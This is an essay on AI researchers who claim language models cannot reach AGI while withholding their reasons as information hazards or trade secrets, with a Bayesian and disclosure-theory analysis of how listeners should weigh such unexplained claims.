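# Private reasons for believing that language models cannot reach AGI, and what withholding them costs

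## The claim that language models cannot reach AGI, and the case for keeping its reasons private

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people can. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs will turn into AGI. Some say they never will, however much companies enlarge them and train them further, and that AGI will have to come from a different kind of system. A few of these researchers won't fully explain why, because they think the explanation could help someone build that system, which they expect to be dangerous.

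### How companies build an LLM, and what the word covers

Companies train current LLMs in stages. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Part of the next stage, post-training, is more prediction, now on answers that people have written or approved as good examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by checking, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code runs. The weights then shift towards whatever the model did on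 its successful attempts. Models pick up useful habits this way, such as dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake, training on labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on these methods, applies the comparison to modern language models, but notes that for agents (LLMs that carry out long tasks with tools) reinforcement learning may now take a larger share of the computing than the comparison suggests.

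People disagree about what counts as an LLM, so sceptics who say that LLMs cannot reach AGI may be making different claims. They might mean that scaling up today's design won be enough, that no network can get there by learning only from text prediction (though the same network might with other training), or that no language model of any architecture can. Steven Byrnes, this section's main example, is a physicist by training who researches AGI safety at the Astera Institute, and he uses the term very broadly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) counts all foundation models as LLMs, including those that handle images, have been through post-training, use tools, or run inside scaffolding (software that feeds a model its tasks and acts on its output).

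He also sets a high bar for AGI. In June 2025 he gave the example of an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention. He cares less about what a system already knows than about whether it can work out for itself what it does not know, as a person can when starting an unfamiliar job.

### The dead-end claim

Byrnes claims that LLMs will never be able to carry out projects of that kind alone, and that they will never scale to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says this will not change with other kinds of data, with RLVR, or with scaffolding, "not with anything else, not soon, not ever". In the same passage he declines to argue for the claim, grants that he could be wrong, and says he does not want to discourage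 anyone from preparing for that possibility.

Byrnes claims that AGI needs certain abilities at which LLMs will always be bad, though they may go on improving without limit at other things. Rising scores in some fields are therefore compatible with his claim. In Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he described his position as the belief that LLMs would "plateau", which suggested that progress would stop. He withdrew the word in a note added to the post in June 2026. Chess engines, he pointed out, show no sign of a plateau, since each new version of the program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet nobody expects a chess engine to run the world. On a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine's score would stick at 50 per cent however well it played.

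A footnote to the 2023 post offers a weaker version of the claim for anyone who finds "never" too strong, in which LLM progress slows so much that another kind of AI reaches AGI first. The claim also allows that an LLM might invent that other kind of AI, and so lead to AGI without becoming AGI itself. Byrnes doubts this too, and expects LLMs to help researchers much as programming tools and search engines do. But he treats this as a separate opinion and says he is not sure that being wrong about it would matter much to him.

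The replacement is usually called a new paradigm, meaning a kind of AI algorithm different enough from LLMs that progress on LLMs is not progress on it. Byrnes expects one that resembles the learning algorithm of the human brain. His evidence that such an algorithm can exist is the brain, whose basic design has to fit in a rather small genome. Human brains still produced farming, science and rockets with no new training data from outside. He says nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, and he hopes the people trying to find out will not succeed until there is a plan for making the resulting AI safe.

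### Neither far off nor safe

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if LLMs can never be AGI, we cannot conclude, as many readers do, that AGI is too distant to worry about, because the wait depends on how different the new paradigm must be from the current one. He lists the main steps that led to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and in 2024 models that reason at length before they answer. A successor that keeps everything up to the transformer would have to replace only a few years of that history, while one that discards neural networks would have to replace about seventy.

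Byrnes's own estimate for the arrival of AGI is "probably 5 to 25 years" from mid-2025, though he warns that it could be less or more and that nobody knows. He answers people who find five years absurdly soon by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning as a whole was a backwater in 2012. He also argues that 25 years isn't absurdly late, because a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time even when there is a fortune to be made from it. He offers these only as rough historical analogies. His estimate shows that a person can completely reject LLMs as a route to AGI and still put a fair amount of probability on AGI within a decade.

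The other common mistake is to conclude that AI isn't dangerous because LLMs can't reach AGI. Byrnes complained about this in 2023 and gave two examples. Venkatesh Rao had argued at length that a powerful AI would need a robot body and, on Byrnes's account, treated this as a reason not to worry at all. Byrnes replied that if bodies are necessary, people will sooner or later build AIs with bodies, and those AIs could be dangerous too. Byrnes also thought Sarah Constantin should have chosen a different title for her post "Why I am not an AI doomer", since she accepted that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making it value human life is hard and perhaps impossible. She disagreed only that it would come soon and through LLMs.

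For him, the claim that LLMs are a dead end makes the outlook worse. When the podcast host Liron Shapira pressed him in early 2026 for his probability of catastrophe from AI, he said ninety per cent if he had to pick a number. He thinks LLMs get most of their competence by imitating what people wrote, and so inherit a good deal of ordinary human decency. A brain-like system would instead get its competence by choosing whatever actions bring about a result. Such systems are ruthless by default, in his view, and nobody has yet worked out how to build a kind one, which is the problem he works on.

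He also expects the new paradigm to need little compute and to arrive suddenly. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Once the approach first looks relevant to AGI, he imagines it would take zero to thirty person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build it, and governments that watched only the giant data centres would miss most of them.

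Few of his colleagues accept this picture. A detailed reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1* argued that a weak and wasteful version of any new method would come first, that people would combine it with LLMs, and that somebody with a large cluster would be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card was enough. It also estimated, from the record of Go programs, that going from skilled human to far beyond the best human takes perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing, which is a substantial gap. Byrnes does not defend the graphics-card figure in the post; he calls it a guess and points to an older essay. But the picture explains why he thinks so much is at stake in a hint, because if the missing idea is small and people already have the hardware at home, publishing a few paragraphs could matter a lot.

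### Two kinds of reason

Byrnes divides the reasons for thinking LLMs are a dead end into empirical and theoretical ones. People with empirical reasons are not very impressed by current models. They expect future models to be better, but calculate that the world will run out of training data or computing power before models reach AGI. Others have a theoretical view about what any AGI must be able to do internally, and they think LLMs are built the wrong way to do it. Byrnes's own doubts are mainly theoretical.

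Part of his theory is public and illustrates this kind of reason. In the interview with Shapira, he asked listeners to imagine millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new data from people. Humanity in a comparable position invented language, mathematics and industry. He does not think the LLMs would, because nearly all of an LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights, which don't change after training, and anything it discovers later has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. He allows that an LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept, but doubts that it could absorb the concept, work with it for months and build the next one on top.

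RLVR does change the weights, but Byrnes argues that it changes them little. He cited a paper which found that the answers a model gives after RLVR usually appear among a thousand attempts by the same model before RLVR. Moving an answer from one chance in a thousand to the first attempt is worth about ten bits of information, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. He estimates that pre-training supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, because a network with random weights would essentially never produce the answer. He developed the argument later that year in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), which centers on the claim that imitation teaches a model something with every token, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. The ten-bit figure relies on a single paper, and Byrnes warned that researchers outside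 the big companies may not know the best current methods.

People can usually give empirical reasons in full safely. A company that reads a calculation of the year in which usable text will run out learns of a problem it probably knew about already, and learns nothing about what to build instead. Theoretical reasons are riskier to share. To persuade an informed critic that LLMs are the wrong construction, a sceptic has to say which operation they cannot perform and show why longer context windows, note-taking or periodic retraining would not supply it. A sceptic who has done this has gone a fair way towards describing a machine that can perform the operation. Byrnes stops before that point, saying that LLMs cannot learn in an open-ended way but declining to discuss how a system could.

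### The argument for silence

Laid out in steps, the reasoning behind that choice is:

1. LLMs lack something that AGI needs.
2. To say convincingly what they lack is to say, at least in part, what to build.
3. If somebody builds it sooner, that is bad, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
4. So whoever knows what is missing should keep the explanation private, even while stating the conclusion in public.

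Byrnes gave a short version of the case for privacy in a footnote to his 2023 post. His ideas about what LLMs lack might be wrong, in which case the world loses nothing if he keeps them to himself, or they might be right, in which case publishing them could bring dangerous AI "marginally sooner". He acknowledged that spreading them would also do some good, but judged that the harm mostly outweighs it.

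The third step depends on Byrnes's view that AGI is held back by a lack of ideas. If the obstacle were computing power, an idea on its own would change little. He thinks the people likely to find the missing ideas are researchers who play with small experimental models and post the results online for anyone to use. On this view, even a pause in training very large models would probably backfire, since it would push talented people towards better algorithms. He wants AI researchers across the field to stop publishing insights relevant to AGI, and their managers to stop tying pay and promotion to publication. He compares the field with SpaceX, which does not publish its engineering in open journals. He did not expect these changes to gain much time, "but maybe a bit", and he said he had no better idea.

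This kind of danger is called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, a mistaken theory of what LLMs lack is not an information hazard, though it may waste people's time. This distinction matches the two halves of Byrnes's footnote. Bostrom also divided such hazards into types, which *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough to create the risk by itself. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which parts of the published literature are important. A withheld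 reason about LLMs would mostly be an idea hazard, but it could also be an attention hazard if the missing piece is already in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

Ordinary secrets seldom create this difficulty for a listener. A drug company can keep its manufacturing process secret and still publish trials showing that patients got better. The United States hid the design of the atomic bomb, but after August 1945 nobody needed to see the design to believe that the bomb worked. In both cases, the secret's owner could prove that the thing worked without revealing how to make it. No comparable demonstration yet supports the forecast that LLMs will fall short of AGI. When the forecast rests on theory, the reasoning is the evidence, so sharing the evidence also gives people trying to build AGI the hint they would want.

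## Who has withheld such reasons, and what exactly they held back

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Byrnes first told readers that he was withholding reasons. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he declined to argue about whether LLMs were a dead end. He said that the post was about something else and that "infohazard issues" made the subject hard to discuss in public anyway. He added that everyone would find out soon enough.

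He was more open about how confident he was. He sorted the possible routes to "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world, into categories ranging from LLMs like those of the day to algorithms that are not deep neural networks. He gave little weight to LLMs or to a wider group of systems around them, though he was more nervous about the wider group because it was bound to include possibilities he had never thought of. He considered algorithms other than deep neural networks the most likely route, and he seemed to be the only full-time researcher on AI catastrophe who did. He told readers only that his reasons were mainly theoretical, and that he had "various idiosyncratic grand ideas" about what powerful AI needs and what LLMs lack.

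### The discussion beneath the 2023 post

When a reader asked how well this view had predicted GPT-4, Byrnes replied that he wasn't trying to convert anyone. He said he had mentioned his opinion in passing, explicitly without justification, and that his record as a forecaster was close to nonexistent. He did give one reason, though. Reading about the brain had persuaded him that an AI needs reinforcement learning to become dangerously capable, and that it must be central to how the AI learns, as he believes it is in the brain. He didn't count RLHF, which he regarded as a finishing step. Elsewhere in the discussion he mentioned flexible hierarchical planning, roughly the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and rearrange them as things change. He wrote that researchers have known for decades that people depend on it, and that nobody can get it to work really well in AI.

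Neither point was a secret, and he assumed other people were working on both. But he called reinforcement learning "just one of many things" that LLMs lack compared with other possible algorithms. He withheld the rest of the list and, presumably, any idea he has of how the brain makes reinforcement learning work so much better than engineers do.

One reader praised Byrnes for being straightforward about what he was not saying. Another asked why he expected a few new insights to speed up AI so much, and acknowledged that the answer might be too hazardous to discuss. Byrnes did not cite a hazard. He replied that good ideas often turn up late for no obvious reason, and gave the example of belief propagation, a method of calculating with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982 and that Byrnes thought somebody could have found twenty years earlier. When it became clear that the reader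 was asking how suddenly AI would improve, Byrnes declined to go on because the question was off topic, and again did not cite a hazard.

Two commenters also withheld ideas of their own. One more or less agreed that no transformer-based language model would become AGI, but thought that a language model with a different architecture or training process would. "Like Byrnes", this commenter preferred not to say much about it, but did say that the missing piece was neither mysterious nor very different from what companies were already deploying. The commenter also feared that various people already knew most of what was needed to build AGI.

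The other commenter also withheld reasons, but thought that neural networks would reach AGI. They said they had predicted in 2015 that networks much like those of the time could scale to AGI with enough computing power, once they could route information flexibly according to the input, which transformers later made possible. They thought GPT-4 still fell short mainly because transformers speed up training, which consolidates past information, far more than they speed up the generation of new experience. They didn't explain further because they thought the details were "probably not best discussed in public".

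Later in 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether scaffolding could turn LLMs into a general intelligence. He mostly expected this to take so much computing power that a better architecture would reach AGI first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the repeated failure of AutoGPT and similar programs, which had a language model set itself tasks in a loop. He also based it on his "private musings" about how an AGI made of scaffolded LLMs would work, which he would not share "for obvious reasons".

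Unlike the others, Ruthenis withheld musings about how LLMs might succeed and what that would take. If they were any good, they would help someone build the system he thought impractical. Outsiders cannot examine these musings, and the reason he gave publicly, the early failures of AutoGPT, no longer gives them much reason to share his hunch, because by March 2026 people debating Byrnes took it for granted that LLM agents could do programming tasks that take a person eight hours.

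### Byrnes adds a second motive

In June 2025, Byrnes stated flatly in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, adding "which I won't argue for here". He did not mention hazards there. He did argue at length for the other half of his view, that a better kind of algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to running a company. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do.

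Byrnes also described how differently people and LLMs pick up skills. A person can start operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot without a research project first, and improves within hours. In the comments, he wrote that researchers who expect LLMs to become AGI would talk about teaching a model to run a restaurant by training it on the emails and files of many successful owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No restaurant owner has ever learned the trade that way, and the data may be slow to collect, expensive or nonexistent. One critic saw no real disagreement, because if AIs can do the gathering and training themselves, the result is an AI that has learned to run a restaurant, whatever the process is called. Byrnes accepted that a lot depends on whether the process would always be quick, cheap and possible. People can have this argument entirely in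 public without saying how the cortex works.

Another reader asked Byrnes to expand his case, pointing out that LLMs were completing longer and longer tasks. He answered that he is generally not very keen to argue about it. Some people want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and don't worry about the danger, and if they are working on the wrong thing, he would rather not talk them out of it. He would also feel bad about discouraging people who are preparing for the possibility that LLMs become dangerous, because he isn't that confident and far too few people are doing this already. He then linked to a comment that gave part of his thinking.

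This motive differs from the one he gave in 2023. A person who fears an information hazard can be happy for everyone to accept the conclusion, as long as nobody learns the mechanism behind it. Here Byrnes worries about people accepting the conclusion, so he would worry equally about an argument with no technical content, such as a calculation that the world will run out of text. The motive also explains why he states his view so flatly and does so little to promote it. It applies only to those two audiences. A civil servant planning for the next decade is in neither and would lose nothing by hearing the reasons, but a public post would reach the two audiences as well.

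### Sutskever's unnamed principle

In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever for the podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company that has no product yet. He explained his doubts about current methods freely. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and computing power. The data is finite, and he doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", though he thinks the companies using them could still earn stupendous revenues.

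Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to another. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. This would help explain why a model can score well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

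He thought evolution might give people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those are recent inventions. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning in general, and that their existence proves a better way is possible. His one reservation was that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make this way of learning harder to copy.

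Patel then asked how companies would have to change their training to get the same result. Sutskever said he had many opinions about this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one that wasn't. He believed a machine learning principle was involved but would not describe it. He had already said that it was not simply a value function, a component that estimates partway through a task how well it is going. He thought value functions make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything they achieve can be achieved more slowly without them.

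Sutskever said that models generalise worse than people, but withheld the principle he thinks would fix this. Anyone can check whether they do. His forecast that current methods will not close the gap is harder to check, because it depends partly on that principle. If he named it, other researchers could investigate whether ordinary training, with more varied tasks, might already be moving models towards it. He estimates that a system will learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, which is close to Byrnes's estimate but doesn't help outsiders judge the principle.

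Sutskever gave no motive beyond "circumstances", but a commercial one is easy to infer. SSI had raised 3 billion dollars and was seeking more at a valuation of 32 billion when Meta tried to buy it. He told Patel that SSI's technical approach was the main thing that set it apart, and that the ideas it was testing were about generalisation. He may also have safety in mind, since he said the whole problem with AGI is its power and that he would like the most powerful systems to be capped in some way, though he never said the principle was too dangerous to publish.

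Later in the interview he said that if one company releases an AI that learns as people do, its rivals won't see how it works, but they will know that something different is possible, "and that is information". His own refusal gave rivals a similar but much weaker hint, that a leading researcher thinks there is a principle to find and that it concerns generalisation.

### What Byrnes published in 2026, and where he stopped

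Byrnes set out more of his case the following March. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argued that a model trained to imitate people cannot pick up their ability to keep learning. In the comments, he imagined training a new LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. The model would then be given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail.

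To produce each token, an LLM passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The ideas of linear algebra build on each other. Understanding eigenvectors, for instance, requires understanding how to multiply matrices. Byrnes thinks a model with none of these ideas in its weights would have to construct them all in sequence during a single pass, and would run out of layers before it finished. He argues that writing notes wouldn't help, because on the next pass the notes would be more text about concepts that the weights don't contain. A student with the same books begins to understand them after some weeks because her brain changes as she reads.

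One participant replied that writing removes the limit. A model could work something out in its later layers and write down a clear explanation, which its early layers could then absorb quickly. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write the explanations it can use most easily. The same participant doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as the invention of linear algebra, since the field already has well-developed concepts. Byrnes answered that no text, whoever wrote it, could get a model without any linear algebra to understand eigenvectors in one run. Another participant found his side convincing. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has done the experiment. He claimed only indirect support, such as the billions companies spend on pre-training data and the trouble LLMs have with unusual private code.

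This argument includes a mechanism and a prediction, and it shows roughly where the undisclosed part of Byrnes's case begins. A reader asked whether a company could let a model learn something from its context, use the result as training data, update the weights, and repeat. Byrnes said such a system might or might not exist, but was outside the scope of the post. If it worked, the learning would come from the program that ran the training loop, and his point about imitation would still stand. The reader was also reluctant to pursue the idea, writing, "There's a limit in how far I want to go brainstorming capabilities improvements".

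The 2025 claim, however, was that LLMs would never reach superintelligence "with anything else" added. The argument about imitation would support that claim only if Byrnes also showed that no such training loop could work, or that a system with a working loop would no longer count as an LLM, and his published case does not establish either.

In June 2026 a reader complained of having to work out, every time Byrnes dismissed LLMs, whether he meant to include LLMs with huge amounts of varied reinforcement learning. Byrnes said he did. He added that he had never published a full case against LLMs becoming a proper superintelligence and didn't plan to, though he had written about some of the many facets of his view in scattered posts and comments. He gave no motive this time. He said he often states opinions without defending them and tries to make clear when he is doing so. The reader was content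 with that, having only wanted "more clarity on which opinion you weren't defending".

Another person in that discussion suspected that LLMs with more reinforcement learning would fall short of AGI without a breakthrough in "either flobination or grinkling", both invented words. The commenter believed that nobody could ever reliably control an AGI, and so deliberately did not say what current systems lacked. Security researchers usually publish flaws so that somebody can fix them, but the commenter reasoned that publishing a flaw nobody can fix only helps attackers. The commenter accepted that experts could work out the answer themselves, and wanted only to keep it from becoming common knowledge. They also doubted that the missing piece would delay AGI for long.

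### The motives compared

Byrnes has given two of the motives in the table below, and his remark of June 2026 supplies a third explanation, that he hasn't written the whole case down. All three can be true at once, but they leave outsiders in different positions. Someone who hasn't written up an argument may be glad to answer a question about it, while someone who fears that sharing it would be dangerous will refuse to answer the question that matters most. Only the commercial motive gives the speaker a financial interest in being believed.

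| Motive | Who | What it leaves open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the reasons could help someone build dangerous AI | Byrnes in 2023; Ruthenis and the two 2023 commenters, by implication; the June 2026 commenter | They can ask which systems the claim covers and how confident the speaker is. They cannot ask for the mechanism, so the central step stays unexamined unless someone else publishes it. |
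| Steering other people's work: the speaker doesn't want certain listeners persuaded | Byrnes in 2025 | The reasons may be harmless in themselves, so people outside those groups can ask for them and may get part of an answer. They should expect the speaker to argue less forcefully than he could. |
| Commercial secrecy: the idea is worth money to a competitor | Sutskever, by inference | They can test the diagnosis now and the cure once the company releases a product or a paper. Until then they have to allow for the speaker's financial interest. |
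| Never written up: the full case exists only in pieces | Byrnes in 2026 | They can collect the pieces, criticise each one and ask questions. They cannot tell which piece the speaker considers decisive, or whether refuting one would change his mind. |

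## How far a listener should move on an unexplained claim

Someone who hears that LLMs are a dead end, and never hears why, has still learned something. A researcher who has studied the question for years is presumably more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule turns that difference into a change of opinion. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

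odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely researchers are to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false. If they would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener's belief should not change.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener gives the claim that LLMs are a dead end a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 1. He asks a competent researcher, who says the claim is true but that she would rather not explain why. He has to guess how often such researchers would give this answer, and how often their unstated reasons are sound. The figures in the table are invented.

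| The researcher's hidden reason | Would answer this way if the claim is true | Would answer this way if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive inspection | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| Would not survive inspection | 10% | 13% | 0.77 | 43% |
| Listener can't tell which | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% |

The 2 per cent allows for a good argument occasionally leading to a false conclusion. Since the listener hears only the statement, he has to use the bottom row and moves from 50 to 67 per cent. If the researcher had shown him her reason, he would have gone up to 91 per cent or down to 43.

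The bare statement doesn't mislead him on average. Given her answer, the chance that her reason is sound is about 49 per cent, and the average of 91 and 43, weighted accordingly, is 67. But he can't tell whether her reason is sound, which matters when he has a decision to make. A funder who would switch money to research on brain-like AI only at 80 per cent confidence will never switch on the bare statement. If the funder could see the reasons, the funder would switch about half the time and be right in ten of every eleven of those cases.

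How far a listener should move also depends on where he starts. If he starts at 10 per cent, the unexplained claim should move him to only 18 per cent, while a sound reason would move him to 53 per cent.

The ratio of 2 also assumes that the listener picked the researcher before he knew her opinion. Most people instead hear such claims when somebody passes on a striking post. If twenty researchers each decide independently whether to speak, the chance that at least one of them calls LLMs a dead end is 99.9 per cent if the claim is true and 96 per cent if it is false. Learning that at least one of them has said it is therefore almost no evidence that it is true. A listener also shouldn't double his odds for each new speaker if they all have the same hidden reason.

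### When the speaker's standing matters

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

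Yudkowsky explained this with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, which is in turn evidence that the claim is true. Someone who already has the argument learns little more from the expert's belief. He compared this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it.

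The same holds in the worked example. Suppose the researcher is unusually careful and speaks from a bad reason half as often as her colleagues. The middle row of the table becomes 5 and 6.5 per cent, the overall ratio rises from 2 to about 2.9, and her statement alone moves the listener to 75 per cent instead of 67. But 5 divided by 6.5 is still 0.77, and the top row hasn't changed. Once he sees her reason, he moves to 91 per cent if it is good or 43 per cent if it is bad, as he would with anyone else.

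Yudkowsky accepted that a speaker's authority always carries some weight, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and may judge a step in an argument by an intuition that took thirty years to acquire. The listener also has to be able to follow the argument. A commenter who revisited the essay in 2024 thought that people often wrongly believe they can, and that popular cranks exploit this because they explain things better than most experts.

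The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the first comment on the essay. He wrote that even people who seem to be giving a full technical case have often presented only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed. The speakers in Yudkowsky's example swear that they have given the best explanation they could give to anyone, whereas Byrnes openly says that he has not published his full case. Readers who find his linear algebra argument weak can therefore discount it, but they can't conclude that the rest of his case is equally weak, and even readers who find it strong have to rely on Byrnes's standing for the rest.

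That standing is hard to assess. Weather forecasters earn theirs from thousands of predictions that anyone can check the next day, and nobody has a record like that on the arrival of AGI. In the discussion beneath *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes called his own forecasting record basically nonexistent and said that his early posts about where GPT models might lead had not been very successful. He was using GPT-4 only for copyediting at the time. He had been impressed less by anything GPT-4 could do than by the fact that some of his friends, "pretty reasonable people" with much more experience of LLMs, thought it was rapidly approaching the singularity. So Byrnes was himself giving some weight to other people's standing.

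Without a track record to go on, a listener can look at how a researcher argues about claims that can be checked. Byrnes has published a lot about the brain and AI safety, he usually says when he is stating an opinion without defending it, and he has no product to sell. These are reasons to think he is careful, and so to move to about 75 per cent instead of 67. They are much weaker evidence that he is right about a question where other careful people disagree with him.

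### What a listener can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model of a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but doesn't. Both concluded that buyers should take his silence as a sign of poor quality.

The same reasoning applies to researchers. Suppose equal numbers of researchers have poor, decent and excellent reasons, which listeners would score 10, 60 and 90 if they saw them. Each researcher wants the highest score, and anyone who stays silent gets the average score of all the silent ones. If showing a reason has no drawback beyond its effect on her score, the researchers with excellent reasons show theirs. The remaining silent researchers then average 35, so those with decent reasons do better by showing theirs as well. Only the poor reasons remain hidden, and listeners can give silent researchers a score of 10.

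In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. A company that publishes good figures, for example, may also help its competitors. If a researcher loses 30 points by showing any reason, one with an excellent reason is left with 60, which is still more than the 35 she would get by saying nothing. One with a decent reason would be left with 30, so she does better by staying silent. Silence might now mean a decent reason or a poor one, but it still rules out an excellent one, because the loss is the same for everybody and an excellent reason more than makes up for it.

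An information hazard changes this. Only a correct theory of what LLMs lack is dangerous to publish, so the penalty for showing a reason rises with its quality. Say that a researcher loses nothing by showing a poor reason, 5 points by showing a decent one and 60 by showing an excellent one. Researchers with excellent reasons would be left with 30 points if they showed them, so they stay silent, as do those with poor reasons. The silent group averages 50 points, so researchers with decent reasons speak, because speaking gets them 55. A listener who gives silence a score of 50 is right on average but 40 points off for each silent researcher, since half of them deserve 90 and the other half 10.

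Real researchers have to estimate the danger themselves, and someone who overrates a poor idea will think it dangerous and hide it too. When a speaker withholds a reason on grounds of safety, a listener therefore learns mainly that the speaker thinks highly of it. Another assumption in the models is that everyone wants to be believed. Byrnes has said that he isn't trying to convert anyone, so he loses less by staying silent, and his silence is weaker evidence of a poor reason than it would be from someone trying to persuade.

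In the table, if half the researchers with sound reasons would publish them and everyone with a bad reason keeps it private, an unexplained claim should move the listener from 50 to only 59 per cent. If fear of the hazard keeps all the sound reasons private, while half the researchers with bad reasons publish theirs and get corrected, the claim should move the listener to 75. A listener who can't tell which case is closer to the truth has little reason to move far from 67.

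### How people treat advice without reasons

People tend to move less than they should. In three studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They suggested this happens because people know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. They also found that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

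*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a similar experiment in which thirty students guessed the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with their own guess and another student's, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Yaniv measured the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the adviser's guess as a fraction of the gap between their guesses. In his sample question, the student guessed 1905 for the canal and the adviser guessed 1830, so a final answer of 1885 would give the advice a weight of 0.27.

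That was also the average weight in the experiment. The other students were about as accurate as the participants, so giving both estimates equal weight would have been reasonable. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight would have been 0.44. Even so, participants got most of the benefit by taking some account of the advice, which cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Moving further would have improved accuracy by only a few per cent more, and that gain was not statistically significant.

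In a second experiment with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's own guess. Students who knew more history gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. Those who knew less showed no such pattern, and gave distant advice a weight of about 0.5. If AI researchers behave similarly, those who know LLMs best and expect most from them will be the least moved by an unexplained claim that LLMs are a dead end.

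People move further towards an adviser who seems expert, but on average still less than halfway. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. The average move was 32 per cent of the way towards an adviser whose description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent towards one described neutrally, and 48 per cent towards one who sounded expert.

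But hidden reasons can't be the whole explanation. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then secretly switched some of the answers. In one experiment with 100 participants, two of the questions presented the participant's own answer as "advice", and an answer they had given for a different country as their own. The 84 people who didn't notice moved only 26 per cent of the way towards what they had originally thought. If people favoured their own opinions because they knew the reasons for them, these participants should have preferred the "advice". Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are wary of other people's claims by default, because other people have their own interests, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this.

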